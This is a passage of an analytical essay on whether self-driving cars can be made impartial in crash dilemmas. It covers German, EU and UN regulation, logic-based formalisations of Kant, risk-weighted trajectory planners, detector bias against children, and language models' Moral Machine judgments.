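The act also does not settle how a car should weigh its passengers against everyone else. The Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr (the transport ministry) addressed this in its regulation on approving and operating such cars, the *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (2022). If the car can save its occupants only by endangering the lives of people outside, their protection must not rank below that of the occupants. Kirchmair traces this rule to a statement by a Mercedes representative that the company's cars would put their owners' safety first, and reports that people call it the "Mercedes rule".

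The Mercedes rule is weaker than the last sentence of Rule 9. Suppose a car with three passengers can either hit a wall, killing all three, or swerve and kill a man on the pavement. Under Rule 9, the car may not sacrifice the man, who has no part in the risk. Under the regulation, a maker could argue that the car had given all four lives equal weight and saved three of them. The regulation's wording also forbids putting passengers first but not last, so a maker who agreed with Kauppinen could still place more of the risk on the car's users.

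Germany's Federal Ministry for Digital and Transport may also have nudged makers toward a decision rule without naming one. Its regulation requires a car to avoid a collision if emergency braking or a swerve that endangers nobody would do so. That duty does not apply when the only way to miss three people is to swerve into a fourth. A cautious maker could take this as a reason to brake and stay in lane, the impartial rule that people liked best in the survey by Paulo and colleagues. But the regulation does not clearly forbid the swerve, and the statutory duty to reduce harm is still a reason to swerve.

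### Should parliament have decided more?

The German federal government defended the act's restraint in its bill. It argued that a law could not regulate dilemmas one by one, because any list would have gaps. It said a general rule was better suited to setting limits for programmers, and that any rule must respect human dignity and the right to life.

Rule 8 of the Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving supports this caution. The commission's members thought that real dilemmas depend too much on the particular situation, including people's unpredictable behaviour, for anyone to program an answer that is beyond ethical question. They also thought that a programmer could not easily turn a court's verdict on one driver into a general instruction. They therefore suggested that an independent public agency collect the lessons from accidents.

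Kirchmair objects that if the law does not say how a car should choose between hitting a larger and a smaller group, the manufacturer will decide, and he thinks private companies should not make life-and-death decisions for everyone on the road. He also argues that software needs much more precise instructions than people do. A driver can follow a general instruction to reduce harm, but a programmer has to turn it into numbers, and different programmers will choose different numbers.

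Kirchmair's legal argument starts from Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which obliges states to take reasonable steps to protect life. If a state forbids cars from saving the larger group, it lets more people die than necessary. If it requires them to save the larger group, it shares responsibility for the deaths in the smaller one. Either choice therefore needs a justification, and so does leaving the choice to companies. Kirchmair thinks the duty to protect life may well favour the larger group, but accepts that Article 2 arguably neither requires nor forbids such a rule.

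Kirchmair cites the Finogenov case to show that the Convention leaves room for it. Russian forces had used gas to end a hostage-taking in a Moscow theatre, and the gas affected the hostages as well as the terrorists. The European Court of Human Rights held that using it did not violate the right to life, partly because the hostages had a real chance of surviving. Someone in the path of a swerving car may have a real chance too. But Kirchmair concedes that the cases differ in an important way, because the gas was also meant to save the hostages themselves, while the car swerves only to save other people.

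The government's defence justifies leaving a long list of cases out of the act, but it does not explain why the act has no general rule about numbers. "Reduce the expected number of deaths" is as abstract as the ban on personal characteristics, and parliament could have added it, or its opposite, in one line. Imperfect results do not rule out a general rule either. The Ethics Commission recognised that putting people before property could go wrong, for example if hitting a road tanker caused an oil spill or if the damage cut off a city's power. It adopted the rule anyway because the rule was feasible and would reduce harm in most cases.

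A better explanation is that the members disagreed about numbers and that a law requiring cars to save the larger group might not have survived in court. These are understandable reasons for a legislature to wait. But Wright, following Kant, holds that only a public authority may settle a dispute about people's rights, and Germany has left the most contested part of this one to engineers.

Kirchmair also doubts that the German position suits other countries. Austria's constitution, for instance, has no explicit guarantee of human dignity. The legal scholar Iris Eisenberger nevertheless argues that Austrian law forbids programming a car to kill as few people as possible, though others in Austria disagree.

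### The European Union

Experts appointed by the European Commission considered the question in September 2020. According to Kirchmair's summary of their report, they doubted that a car could easily switch from its general program for reducing risk to a special one for dilemmas. They declined to offer a solution for every dilemma and wanted the public to help find one.

Two years later, the European Commission issued binding rules in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which governs the approval of fully automated vehicles. Its second annex, which Kirchmair quotes, contains almost the same ban as the German act. When a risk to one human life or another is unavoidable, the system may not weigh people by personal characteristics or rank the lives of people outside the vehicle below those of people inside.

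Under the next provision, which has no counterpart in the German act, makers should take the vulnerability of road users into account when they decide how a car should avoid a collision or soften it. If vulnerability includes an old man's brittle bones, this conflicts with the ban on personal characteristics. The two are compatible if vulnerability means only exposure, such as being on a bicycle rather than inside a car, which seems the better reading.

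The annex is no clearer than the German act on how a car should choose between larger and smaller groups. It requires cars to minimise risks to their occupants and other road users, which might mean steering toward one person to save three. Kirchmair thinks this depends on how one interprets the text.

The European Commission limited the regulation to three kinds of self-driving vehicle: those that carry people or goods within a predefined area, those that travel a fixed route between two points, and cars that park themselves. Member states keep the right to regulate how safely these vehicles operate in traffic.

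Lawmakers have since changed the regulation but left the annex containing the ban as it was. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) adds detailed requirements for cars that park themselves, including a top speed of 30 kilometres per hour. It also prepares for unlimited sales of these cars, whereas the small-series scheme allowed at most 1,500 registrations of a vehicle type per year. The new rules require the parking system to avoid every collision with people or obstacles in its path, which is easier at low speed in a garage than on a main road.

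### The United States and the United Nations

Kirchmair found in 2023 that neither the US federal government nor any state regulated crash dilemmas. A 2021 Arizona law, for example, allows cars without a human driver if they obey traffic law and can bring themselves into a "minimal risk condition" when the driving system fails. A car in that condition is less likely to crash, but the requirement does not determine whom to hit if a crash is unavoidable. Kirchmair expects manufacturers to avoid the subject unless the law forces them to address it, because discussing whom a car would kill does not help sell it.

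Governments are also working on common international rules. The United Nations forum for vehicle regulations adopted UN Regulation No. 185 on automated driving systems at its June session (WP.29, 2026). It covers the approval of passenger cars, buses, goods vehicles and some light four-wheelers. The European Commission has already begun to align its definitions with the UN's work. If many countries approve cars under this regulation, its treatment of personal features will affect far more people than the German act does.

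### Has a regulator tested a car for partiality?

The German and European rules let authorities test cars, but this does not show that any authority has tested for partiality. In Germany, the maker must formally declare that its car meets the conditions of section 1e(2), including the ban on weighting by personal characteristics. The German federal government proposed that, for a transitional period, this declaration should be enough wherever the authorities could not yet check a technical requirement.

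Germany's Federal Ministry for Digital and Transport added a testing procedure in 2022. The Federal Motor Transport Authority, which approves vehicles, picks scenarios from a catalogue that the maker supplies. Testers drive the car in real traffic and also use simulations and a test track, where dummies can stand in for pedestrians. They must check every relevant requirement of the regulation at least in simulation. These requirements should include the ban, since the regulation ties the choice of manoeuvre to section 1e(2).

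However, none of the listed criteria for passing requires testers to replace a man with a woman, or a child with a pensioner, and see whether the car's path changes. The car must not hit a pedestrian who crosses at up to 7 kilometres per hour or a cyclist who crosses at up to 25. When it turns across oncoming traffic that has priority, it must leave the other vehicle more than three seconds from a collision. A car could meet all the criteria and still hit the older person whenever it had to hit someone.

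The test cases must also be able to show that the car is safer than a human-driven one. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 similarly requires ministers to frame safety principles so that these cars are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. But a car can be much safer than a human driver and still be partial. Suppose that, over the same distance, human drivers kill ten men and ten women, while self-driving cars kill four men and two women. The self-driving cars are safer for both sexes, but if more men died because the software braked later for them, it would still be treating men's lives as worth less.

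The European rules for parking cars come closer to testing a personal feature. Under the European Commission's 2026 regulation, testers place the "smallest relevant object" in the car's way and check that the car stops. The manufacturer specifies this object, which represents the smallest vulnerable road user that the system can detect. The test can show whether a car detects a small child, but not whether it would spare one person rather than another.

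Regulators could also look for partiality after a car is on the road. The Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr lets the German authority demand access to a manufacturer's software and algorithms, which may be more useful than crash records. The Bundesregierung's bill required keepers to store data after an accident, including the car's position, speed, acceleration and software version, but not how the software classified the people around it. From those data alone, an investigator could not tell whether the victim's age had influenced the car's path.

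## Can an impartial rule be written into a driving system?

Germany forbids carmakers to weigh people by personal characteristics, but programmers still have to turn that ban into software. They must state the rule precisely enough for a computer to apply it, and then make the car's choice of path obey it. Researchers working on stating the rule mostly use formal logic, and some have tried to formalise Kant's ethics as a whole. Engineers working on the choice of path mostly use numerical scores.

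### The universal law formula as a program

Kant's ethics appeals to programmers because it produces rules, which computers handle well. *Prospects for a Kantian Machine* (Powers, 2011) considers three ways a machine might apply the universal law formula. It could deduce actions directly from facts, use commonsense reasoning in which new information can overturn a conclusion, or revise its commitments until they fit together, much as people revise their beliefs.

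Simple deduction does not achieve much without background knowledge. For example, a computer can derive a contradiction from "I will borrow money by making a false promise" only if it also has facts about how lenders react to false promises.

In *Automated Kantian Ethics*, Singh (2022) supplied facts of this kind to Isabelle, a program that helps people construct proofs and checks every step. Singh writes a maxim as a triple (C, A, G), meaning "in circumstances C, do act A for goal G". Following the philosopher Christine Korsgaard, Singh prohibits a maxim if it would stop achieving its goal once everyone acted on it. The rule took about 100 lines of code on top of an existing logic of obligation.

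Given a few assumptions, the program can distinguish lies from jokes. A lie achieves its goal only if somebody believes it, while a joke can amuse people who know it is untrue. Singh assumes that if everyone lied about something, nobody would believe the lie. Isabelle then proves that lying is prohibited and joking is permissible.

Olson (2026), in *Formalizing Kantian Ethics*, works through Kant's false promise in a newer logic. Karli wants money to travel and is thinking of getting it from Jan by falsely promising to repay her. The computer has three facts:

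1. Somebody else also wants money to travel.
2. A promise to repay brings in money only if the other person believes it.
3. People believe such promises only if nobody makes false ones.

The computer turns Karli's maxim into a universal law, under which everyone who wants travel money makes a false promise to somebody. By fact 1, at least one other person then makes a false promise. By fact 3, nobody believes promises to repay, and by fact 2, Karli's promise cannot bring her any money. But when Karli acts on her maxim, she treats her promise as a way to get money. This commits her to saying that the promise both works and does not work, so the maxim is impermissible.

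The proof is valid, but fact 3 is false in the real world, where people break promises every day and banks still lend. Olson acknowledges that the practice of promising survives occasional breaches, and plans to add expressions such as "few" and "most" to the logic.

### Choosing the description

A harder problem is that somebody has to describe the act before the proof begins. Olson notes that the computer might permit a murder if we described it, truthfully, as destroying a collection of cells. Singh gives the example of the maxim "When my name is John Doe, I will lie to get some ...". It passes the test because so few people have that name, much as Parfit's thief passed by stealing only from women eating strawberries. Olson leaves circumstances out of maxims to prevent this trick, but the programmer can still choose a convenient description of the act or its purpose.

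A carmaker could adopt the maxim of hitting the less attractive of two people so that the more attractive one survives. This maxim passes Singh's and Olson's tests because it would still achieve its goal if every car followed it.

The carmaker could change the purpose to "so that better-looking people can live in safety". The maxim then seems to fail, because a good-looking woman would not be safe from a car that had to choose between her and someone better-looking. A Kantian wants this verdict, but the reason for it is bad, because it would also rule out "Toss a coin, so that the winner can live in safety", since the winner might lose the next toss. People who applied the universal law formula by hand had the same trouble with looks, and using a theorem prover does not remove it.

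### The humanity formula as a program

Kantians usually rely on the humanity formula in cases like this. Lindner and Bentzen (2018), in *A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative*, turned it into software that checks a model of a situation. The model lists the possible actions and, for each one, what it causes, whom it helps or harms, and its goals.

In this system, an action treats a person as an end if at least one of its goals benefits her and none harms her. On the narrow reading of "means", an action treats her as a means if something that affects her helps to bring about a goal. On the wide reading, it does so if one of its direct consequences affects her. An action is permissible if everyone it treats as a means is also treated as an end.

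Suppose Bob borrows 100 dollars from Alice and intends to keep the money. The borrowing affects Alice and brings about Bob's goal, so he treats her as a means on both readings. His goal harms her, and he has no goal that benefits her, so he does not treat her as an end. The software therefore forbids the act.

We can apply the same definitions to a car whose brakes have failed, with three people ahead and one man at the roadside. The narrow reading permits the car to swerve, because the man's death does not help to save the three. The wide reading forbids this, because his death is a direct consequence of swerving and no goal of the manoeuvre benefits him.

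Whether the car may stay on course depends on how the programmer writes down the causes. In one of Lindner and Bentzen's examples, Bob stands by while Alice drowns. In their model, she drowns if there has been an accident and Bob does not rescue her. Deleting "Bob stands by" from the model does not save her, so standing by does not count as a cause of her drowning, and both readings permit it. To make the software favour a rescue, they had to add the principle that it should choose the permitted action whose goals benefit the most people.

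Whether a car may stay on course can depend on how the programmer describes the same crash. If the programmer writes "the three die if the car does not swerve", staying on course is permissible. If the programmer writes "the three die if the car stays on course", the wide reading forbids both staying on course and swerving.

Neither reading detects partiality, which matters more for our question. The model includes the harms and the goals, but not the reason the car hits one person rather than another. A car that swerves into a man because he is unattractive therefore has the same model, and gets the same verdict, as one that swerves into him because a coin came up heads.

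It is much easier to formalise impartiality directly. Let s stand for the structural features of a crash, p for the personal features of the people in it, and m(s, p) for the manoeuvre the car makes. The car is impartial if

m(s, p) = m(s, p′)

for every s and every pair p and p′. If the car tosses coins, the probability of each manoeuvre must be equal instead. A programmer can work with this equation without writing down any maxims. The Kantian argument gives the maker a reason to adopt the equation, and the car does not have to repeat that argument on the road. The difficulty of description does not disappear, though, because somebody still has to decide which facts belong in s and which in p.

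### Checking the law before the ethics

Wright holds that law takes priority over private ethical opinion, and uses logic to find which legal duties conflict. Wright proposes answer set programming, in which a programmer writes rules with their exceptions and the computer finds every set of conclusions that fits them without contradiction.

In our crash, the duty not to kill the man at the roadside conflicts with the duty of care to the three people ahead, so the computer has to add an exception to one of these duties. One consistent set of duties requires the car to avoid people ahead unless it would have to steer into somebody else. Another forbids the car to steer into anybody unless more people would otherwise die.

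The software then chooses between these sets, and in Wright's proposal it minimises harm only as a last resort. A ban on using personal characteristics would apply before this choice and remove any set that included a duty to spare women or the young.

An advantage of this procedure is that the software can report which exception it relied on, so a court could examine its reasoning. However, *Rightful Machines and Dilemmas* expresses some reservations about answer set programming and suggests that a logic of belief revision, the last of Powers's three options, might be better.

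All these systems start from statements such as "swerving kills the man". A car's sensors give it probabilities instead, and it has to make a new choice many times a second. A company could use a theorem prover to check a general rule during design, but steering the car would require something faster.

### Scoring the paths

A trajectory planner is the part of a driving system that compares possible paths and picks one. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) describes one built to account for how each path distributes risk. At every time step, the planner generates many paths and calculates the risk that each poses to each road user. It first looks for paths that keep every risk below a maximum acceptable level. For example, it stays behind a cyclist if overtaking would be too dangerous. Among the acceptable paths, it picks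 the one with the best combined score for risk, comfort and travel time. If no path is acceptable, as would normally be the case in a crash dilemma, it chooses based on risk alone.

The risk to a person i is

Rᵢ = pᵢ · Hᵢ

where pᵢ is the probability of a collision and Hᵢ is the harm it would do, on a scale from 0 to 1. The harm estimate is based on the likelihood of serious injury in American crash data. It depends on the masses and speeds of the two parties, the angle and point of impact, and whether the person has the protection of a vehicle. Geisslinger and colleagues deliberately left out age and sex.

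The planner combines several principles in the cost of risk. The Bayes term is the average risk to everyone in the scene, so minimising it also minimises total risk. The equality term is the average difference in risk between pairs of people. The maximin term depends on the worst harm anyone could suffer, however unlikely it is. There is also a responsibility term, which gives less weight to the risk of someone who created the danger. Without that last term, the cost is

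J = w_B · (average risk) + w_E · (average difference in risk) + w_M · (worst harm)^γ

The weights w set how much each principle counts, and γ, which is at least 1, reduces the influence of the worst harm because that harm is usually unlikely.

Suppose a car has two possible paths past a cyclist and an oncoming driver. Being hit would cause a harm of 0.8 to the cyclist and 0.2 to the driver. These numbers are invented, and much higher than on a normal drive.

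| | Path A | Path B |
|---|---|---|
| Risk to the cyclist | 5% × 0.8 = 0.040 | 3.5% × 0.8 = 0.028 |
| Risk to the driver | 2% × 0.2 = 0.004 | 11% × 0.2 = 0.022 |
| Total risk | 0.044 | 0.050 |
| Average risk | 0.022 | 0.025 |
| Difference in risk | 0.036 | 0.006 |

The worst possible harm is 0.8 on both paths, so the maximin term makes no difference. With no equality term, the car takes path A, which has the lower average risk. If equality counts as much as average risk, the terms add up to 0.022 + 0.036 = 0.058 for path A and 0.025 + 0.006 = 0.031 for path B, so the car takes path B. It takes path B whenever the weight on equality is more than a tenth of the weight on average risk. This raises the total risk from 0.044 to 0.050. In a thousand such encounters, we would expect about 50 serious injuries instead of 44, but they would be divided more evenly between cyclists and drivers.

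Someone who cares about fairness might accept that trade-off. But the equality term can also make the car choose a path that is worse for everybody. Suppose path B is blocked and the only alternative to path A is path C, on which the cyclist and the driver each face a risk of 0.050. The difference between their risks is zero, so path C scores 0.050. This is lower than path A's 0.058, so the car takes path C, although both people would be safer on path A. Philosophers call this problem levelling down. A maker can prevent it by having the planner discard any path that is worse for everyone than another available path, and only then compare scores.

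In the crash with three people ahead and one at the roadside, the equality term doesn't affect the choice if everyone the car hits will die. Leaving out the passengers, the risks are 1, 1, 1 and 0 if the car stays on course, and 0, 0, 0 and 1 if it swerves. In both cases, three of the six pairs differ by 1, so the average difference is 0.5. The worst harm is also the same. Only the average risk differs, at 3/4 for staying and 1/4 for swerving, so the car swerves. A maker who installed this planner would have adopted the fewest-deaths rule, perhaps without anyone at the company having discussed it. German law neither clearly requires nor clearly permits that rule.

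### What the planners achieve

Geisslinger and colleagues tested their planner in 2,000 simulated scenarios, some recorded in real traffic and others designed to be dangerous. They compared it with a selfish planner, which minimised only the car's risk, and a standard one that ignored risk. Among the 100 highest risks for each group of road users, the risks to pedestrians and cyclists were much lower under their planner than under the selfish one, while the risk to the car was similar.

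In the simulated accidents, the total harm to other road users was about the same under the ethical and selfish planners, but there were few accidents to compare. Geisslinger and colleagues gave all the principles equal weight and tested them together, so the results do not show how much the equality term alone added to total risk. They also left out the responsibility term because the simulated road users did not react to the car.

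Later planners have kept much of this design. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) uses the Bayes, equality and maximin terms to train a car by trial and error, though the car may also learn things in training that these terms don't specify. The method also lets the maker give extra weight to pedestrians and cyclists. In the two-path example, doubling the weight of the cyclist's risk would raise path A's total to 0.084 and path B's to 0.078, so the car would take path B even without an equality term.

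Geisslinger and colleagues want society to agree on the weights, but they also want users to have some choice. Letting a passenger adjust the balance between average risk and equality would not make the car partial, because the weights apply to principles and not to people. But a cyclist's risk would then depend on the opinions of whoever owned the car behind her.

In *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025) point out that human drivers settle such trade-offs case by case, while manufacturers have to settle them for all their vehicles at once. They interviewed 18 experts and propose that cars respond to the reasons people have for driving as they do. Safety would come first, but a car could sometimes break a traffic rule if obeying it strictly would defeat an important value.

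In the main example, a car is stuck behind a cyclist on a road with solid double lines, and its passenger has an important meeting. This approach might suit everyday driving better than a fixed formula, but it makes impartiality harder to protect. If the car may consider why the passenger is in a hurry, the maker has to ensure that the car does not take more risks with the cyclist for an executive than for a cleaner.

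### Can a car be fair by not looking?

Bigman and Gray suggest a simpler way to build an impartial car. They write that it may be hard to program a deep belief in equality, but a car can treat lives equally in practice if it ignores features such as age, sex and class, or does not detect them. They add that this suits what self-driving cars can currently do.

The method works when the planner's inputs are the same for both people. Suppose a man and a woman are standing at equal distances from the car, and the software represents each only as "pedestrian, standing still" at a certain position. If they swap places, the inputs stay the same, so the car makes the same choice. The software has no information about either person's sex, so the maker does not have to trust it to disregard sex.

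But other inputs can stand in for a feature that the maker has removed. Geisslinger and colleagues calculate harm from the sudden change in a person's speed when the car hits them. For a pedestrian who is standing still, their formula reduces to

Δv = v · m_car / (m_car + m_person)

where v is the car's speed and m is mass. Suppose a car weighing 1,600 kilograms is travelling at 10 metres per second and must hit either a child of 20 kilograms or an adult of 80. The change in speed is 9.88 metres per second for the child and 9.52 for the adult. The calculated harm is therefore slightly greater for the child, and if everything else is equal, the car hits the adult.

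Since men are heavier than women on average, such a car would also hit men more often than women in one-against-one crashes. It would hit a large person rather than a slim one every time. Visitors to the Moral Machine expressed the same preferences, but here they result from a physics formula without anyone programming them. Body size is a personal feature, so this car would not be impartial in the strict sense. Once someone notices the problem, the maker can easily fix it by assuming the same mass for every pedestrian, though this makes the estimate of harm slightly less accurate.

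A pedestrian's speed is more difficult because the car has to use it. An old man may still be in the road when a younger woman who set out at the same time has reached the pavement, and the car has to respond to where he is. The car is still impartial, since it would treat the woman the same way if she walked as slowly, but old people may face more danger as a result.

The responsibility term can make location a proxy for status. It can lead the planner to count a pedestrian's risk for less if she is somewhere she may not legally walk. If poorer districts have fewer crossings, their residents will more often have to cross illegally, so the planner will more often discount their risk, without needing any information about their income.

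Removing personal features from the harm estimate also does not change how the planner calculates the probability of a collision. The planner has to predict where people will go, and Geisslinger and colleagues use a neural network for this. A good prediction might depend on age, because a small child is more likely than an adult to run into the road. If the network distinguishes children from adults, a person's age affects pᵢ, and therefore Rᵢ, even though it does not affect Hᵢ.

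A maker could prevent the network from distinguishing children from adults, but the car would then have less reason to slow down near a playground. This is a serious drawback, since slowing down early can prevent a crash altogether. It seems better to let the car use age when it sets its speed, but not when it has to choose between two people. Makers would then need to keep two sets of predictions, one for careful driving and one for crash dilemmas, and the equation for impartiality would apply only to the second. Even then, age might still affect who is in danger when a dilemma arises, because the car might have slowed down earlier for a child.

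### Doing what duty requires without a sense of duty

A Kantian might object that none of these cars would be moral even if they worked perfectly. Kant distinguished acting in conformity with duty from acting from duty. In his example, a shopkeeper who charges everyone a fair price because honesty is good for business acts in conformity with duty, but his action has no moral worth. A car that is as likely to spare a plain man as a handsome one has even less claim to moral worth, since it has no motive at all.

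*Rightful Machines and Dilemmas* describes a dilemma about building ethical machines. If a machine cannot freely choose its principles, it can only imitate ethical action. If it can, forcing it to obey built-in ethical rules would violate its freedom, an objection the paper takes from the philosopher Ryan Tonkens. Current self-driving cars do not seem to raise the second problem. When engineers call a car autonomous, they mean roughly what the philosopher Misselhorn calls the technical sense, that it operates independently, and not Kant's sense, that it sets its own ends.

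*Rightful Machines and Dilemmas* avoids the first problem by holding machines only to legal duties, which require no moral motive. This is a good answer from the point of view of people on the road. An unattractive man can demand that his looks not count against him, and a car that ignores them meets that demand, so it would be odd for him to complain that the car doesn't also respect him.

The motives that matter morally are those of the people who build the car. Olson wants machines to do the right thing for the right reasons, and designed a logic that evaluates an act together with its purpose. But putting a symbol for a purpose in a program does not give the program that purpose. The logic would be more useful for examining the maker's maxims, since a company can decide that its cars will ignore pedestrians' appearance because it believes in equal worth or because it fears a lawsuit,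 and the cars would behave the same in both cases.

The lack of a moral motive does matter when a rule doesn't work as intended. A driver who believed in equal worth would have a reason to change her habits if she discovered that she tended to steer toward heavier people. The planner with the mass formula has no such reason, so it will keep hitting the heavier person until someone at the company checks its behavior and corrects it.

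## Do trained systems pick up the preferences the rule forbids?

An engineer could read the code of the planner with the mass formula and find the fault. Many newer driving systems use neural networks instead of such a formula. Training adjusts a network's millions or billions of numbers, called parameters, until its output resembles the driving in the data. No single parameter is a rule about age or sex, but the network may still respond to both if the drivers it learned from did.

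### How much of the driving is learned

In an end-to-end driving system, one network turns raw sensor data into steering commands. Tesla completed its switch to this design in September 2024, when it replaced the last hand-written driving commands in its software, according to Fortune (2025). Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) lists Wayve and Waabi as taking the same approach.

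These systems have begun to carry passengers. In September 2026, Wayve launched a robotaxi in London and Tesla put a few driverless Cybercabs on the road in Austin (The Information, *In London, Wayve Launched Its Own Robotaxi*). Mercedes-Benz has agreed to build Wayve's software into its cars within two years (Lambert, 2026, *Mercedes-Benz signs deal to put Wayve AI Driver in cars*). The ride-hailing company Bolt plans a European fleet of at least 25,000 robotaxis running on Nvidia's Alpamayo software, and will start by collecting data in Madrid in 2027 (Lambert, 2026, *Lucid's 25,000 Bolt robotaxis will run on Nvidia's self-driving software*).

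Waymo also relies on large learned models but rejects the pure end-to-end design. Its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes a separate validation layer that checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic law. This layer probably helps less in a crash dilemma than on an ordinary drive, because it blocks paths that risk a collision and in a dilemma every path risks one. Waymo does not explain how the car would then choose.

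Language models play a smaller part in Waymo's cars. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a vision-language model that interprets images using knowledge learned partly from text. The model might recognise a burning vehicle ahead and prompt the car to take another route. Waymo finds such models too slow for real-time control and poor at judging space, so a faster network does the driving. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* adds that vision-language models can overlook objects or report ones that are not there.

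Nvidia gives its language-based model a larger role. Alpamayo 2 Super, released in August 2026, has 34 billion parameters and reasons about a scene in steps before planning a path. Nvidia shrinks it to about two billion parameters for use in a car, according to Nikkei Business' *E2E自動運転サミット2026 イベントリポート* (2026). A conventional system also proposes a path, and an arbitration layer picks one of the two. Engineers could put an explicit impartial rule in that layer, but the rule could only choose between those two paths.

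Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, sees learning from people as an advantage. According to Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving*, he wrote that self-driving cars constantly face "mini-trolley problems" and that they learn values "aligned with what humans value" by training on human data. One of his examples is whether to drive around a puddle or briefly enter an empty oncoming lane.

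Human drivers are not impartial toward pedestrians. *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding* (Yoldas, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2015 American study in which Black pedestrians waited 32 per cent longer than white ones for drivers to let them cross. Few of those drivers would have defended this. A network that imitated them may handle puddles well, but it would also learn habits that conflict with the drivers' own values.

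### Whom do detectors miss?

A car also has to detect people before it can treat them equally. Pedestrian detectors are trained networks that draw a box around each person in a camera image. Their miss rate is the share of people they fail to box correctly.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Bias Behind the Wheel*, tested eight detectors on 8,311 street images from four datasets. Two annotators judged each pedestrian's sex and whether the person was a child or an adult. Labels for skin tone came from a single American dataset. Averaged over the eight detectors, the miss rates were:

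| Groups compared | First group | Second group | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children and adults | 43.89% | 23.75% | 20.14 |
| Women and men | 21.52% | 20.32% | about 1.2 |
| Dark-skinned and light-skinned people | 29.71% | 30.15% | −0.44 |

All eight detectors missed children significantly more often than adults, and choosing a more accurate detector would not remove the inequality. Faster R-CNN, one of the best, missed 5.24 per cent of adults and 26.06 per cent of children, so a child was about five times as likely as an adult to go undetected. PRNet, the worst, missed 44.69 per cent of adults and 61.25 per cent of children, so a child was about 1.4 times as likely to go undetected.

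Darkness made detection worse for everyone and more unequal. At night the detectors missed 63.20 per cent of children and 37.72 per cent of adults. They also missed 36.57 per cent of women and 33.20 per cent of men, though these two rates were almost identical by day. The figures for children are less certain because the images contained only 591 children, compared with 19,524 adults, and the dataset recorded entirely at night had 68 children.

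*Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* (2019), an earlier study by Martim Brandão, also reports that detectors missed children more often. This was true of all 24 of the best-performing methods, although the average gap was much smaller. Brandão suggests that children are harder to detect because they are small and often run, play or bend down. They may also be rare in training images because they are in school when researchers record the streets. Li and colleagues likewise found that children and undetected pedestrians tended to take up little space in the image.

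The findings on skin tone conflict. Li and colleagues found no significant difference on average, although three of their four general-purpose detectors missed light-skinned people significantly more often. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues, 2025) cites research that found more misses among people with darker skin, and precision 2.8 per cent lower for them in poor light. The studies used different detectors and measures, and Li and colleagues' data included only 789 dark-skinned pedestrians, so the evidence does not support a general claim in either direction.

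Khoshkdahan and colleagues studied posture, using 194,909 pedestrians from 31 European cities. Their eight detectors more often missed people who were seen from the side, had straight arms or had their legs together. Side views matter most because people crossing the road usually appear that way to an approaching car. Posture is not a personal feature, but it could correlate with one. An old man who shuffles with his legs close together might be harder to detect than a young man in mid-stride, even if the detector does not respond to age itself.

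Makers can lower the miss rate by having the car act on less certain detections, but the car will then brake more often for people who aren't there. One detector in the same study, ALFNet, missed about 7 per cent of people when the researchers counted every detection and 61 per cent when they counted only those with a confidence of at least 0.75.

Vision-language models are also more accurate about some groups of people than others. *AutoTrust* (2024) tested how accurately these models answer questions about driving scenes. General-purpose models did 5 to 10 per cent better on younger pedestrians than on older ones, and were less accurate about people who were not white. Among models built for driving, one did worse on Asian pedestrians and another on white ones.

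These figures come from research models that examined single images, so they are not miss rates for robotaxis. Waymo's cars, by contrast, combine cameras with radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. The studies show that a detector can miss some groups of people more often than others without anyone intending it, but measuring that gap for a particular car requires testing that car.

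### How a missed child defeats an impartial rule

Suppose a car's brakes fail with a child in one path and an adult in the other. Its planner doesn't use age. It selects a path that seems empty over one that seems occupied, and selects either with equal probability if the paths seem equal. Let c be the probability that the car fails to detect the child and a the probability that it fails to detect the adult, and assume that the two failures are independent.

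If the car detects only the adult, it drives into the child, because that path looks empty. If it detects only the child, it hits the adult. If it detects both or neither, the coin gives each of them an even chance. The probability that the child is the one it hits is therefore

c(1 − a) + ½[(1 − c)(1 − a) + ca] = ½ + ½(c − a)

With the average miss rates from Li and colleagues, the child's chance of dying would be 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2014, or about 60 per cent, even though the rule is meant to give both people equal chances. This result is also the opposite of the common preference for sparing the child.

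A car on the road takes many images, which should narrow the gap. If it takes ten images a second and each miss is independent of the last, it needs 1.78 images on average to detect the child and 1.31 to detect the adult. It therefore detects the child about 0.05 seconds later, and at 10 metres per second it travels about half a metre further in that time. But misses are unlikely to be independent. A detector that misses a child because she is small and poorly lit will probably miss her in the next image too.

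The planner can therefore satisfy the equation for impartiality, m(s, p) = m(s, p′), even if the car as a whole does not. The planner responds only to the structural features it receives, but the child's age and size affect whether the car detects her at all. A maker that wants an impartial car must apply the equation to the whole system, from the sensors to the wheels. German law may not require this, because a car that never detected the child has not obviously weighted her by a personal characteristic.

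### Language models and the Moral Machine

Partiality could enter a trained system through text as well as through detection. Language models learn from what people have written, including their views about whose lives matter. Researchers have given these models written versions of Moral Machine dilemmas.

*Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (Takemoto, 2026) is the largest of these comparisons. It covers 75 model configurations with between 0.27 billion and 1,000 billion parameters. Some of the parameter counts are estimates because companies do not disclose them. Each model judged up to 10,000 dilemmas that varied the same nine factors as the original experiment. Models that reason at length before answering judged 5,000 because they took longer.

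For every model, Takemoto calculated nine gaps like the ΔP for age in the human data. The distance between a model and people is

D = √[Σ (mⱼ − hⱼ)²]

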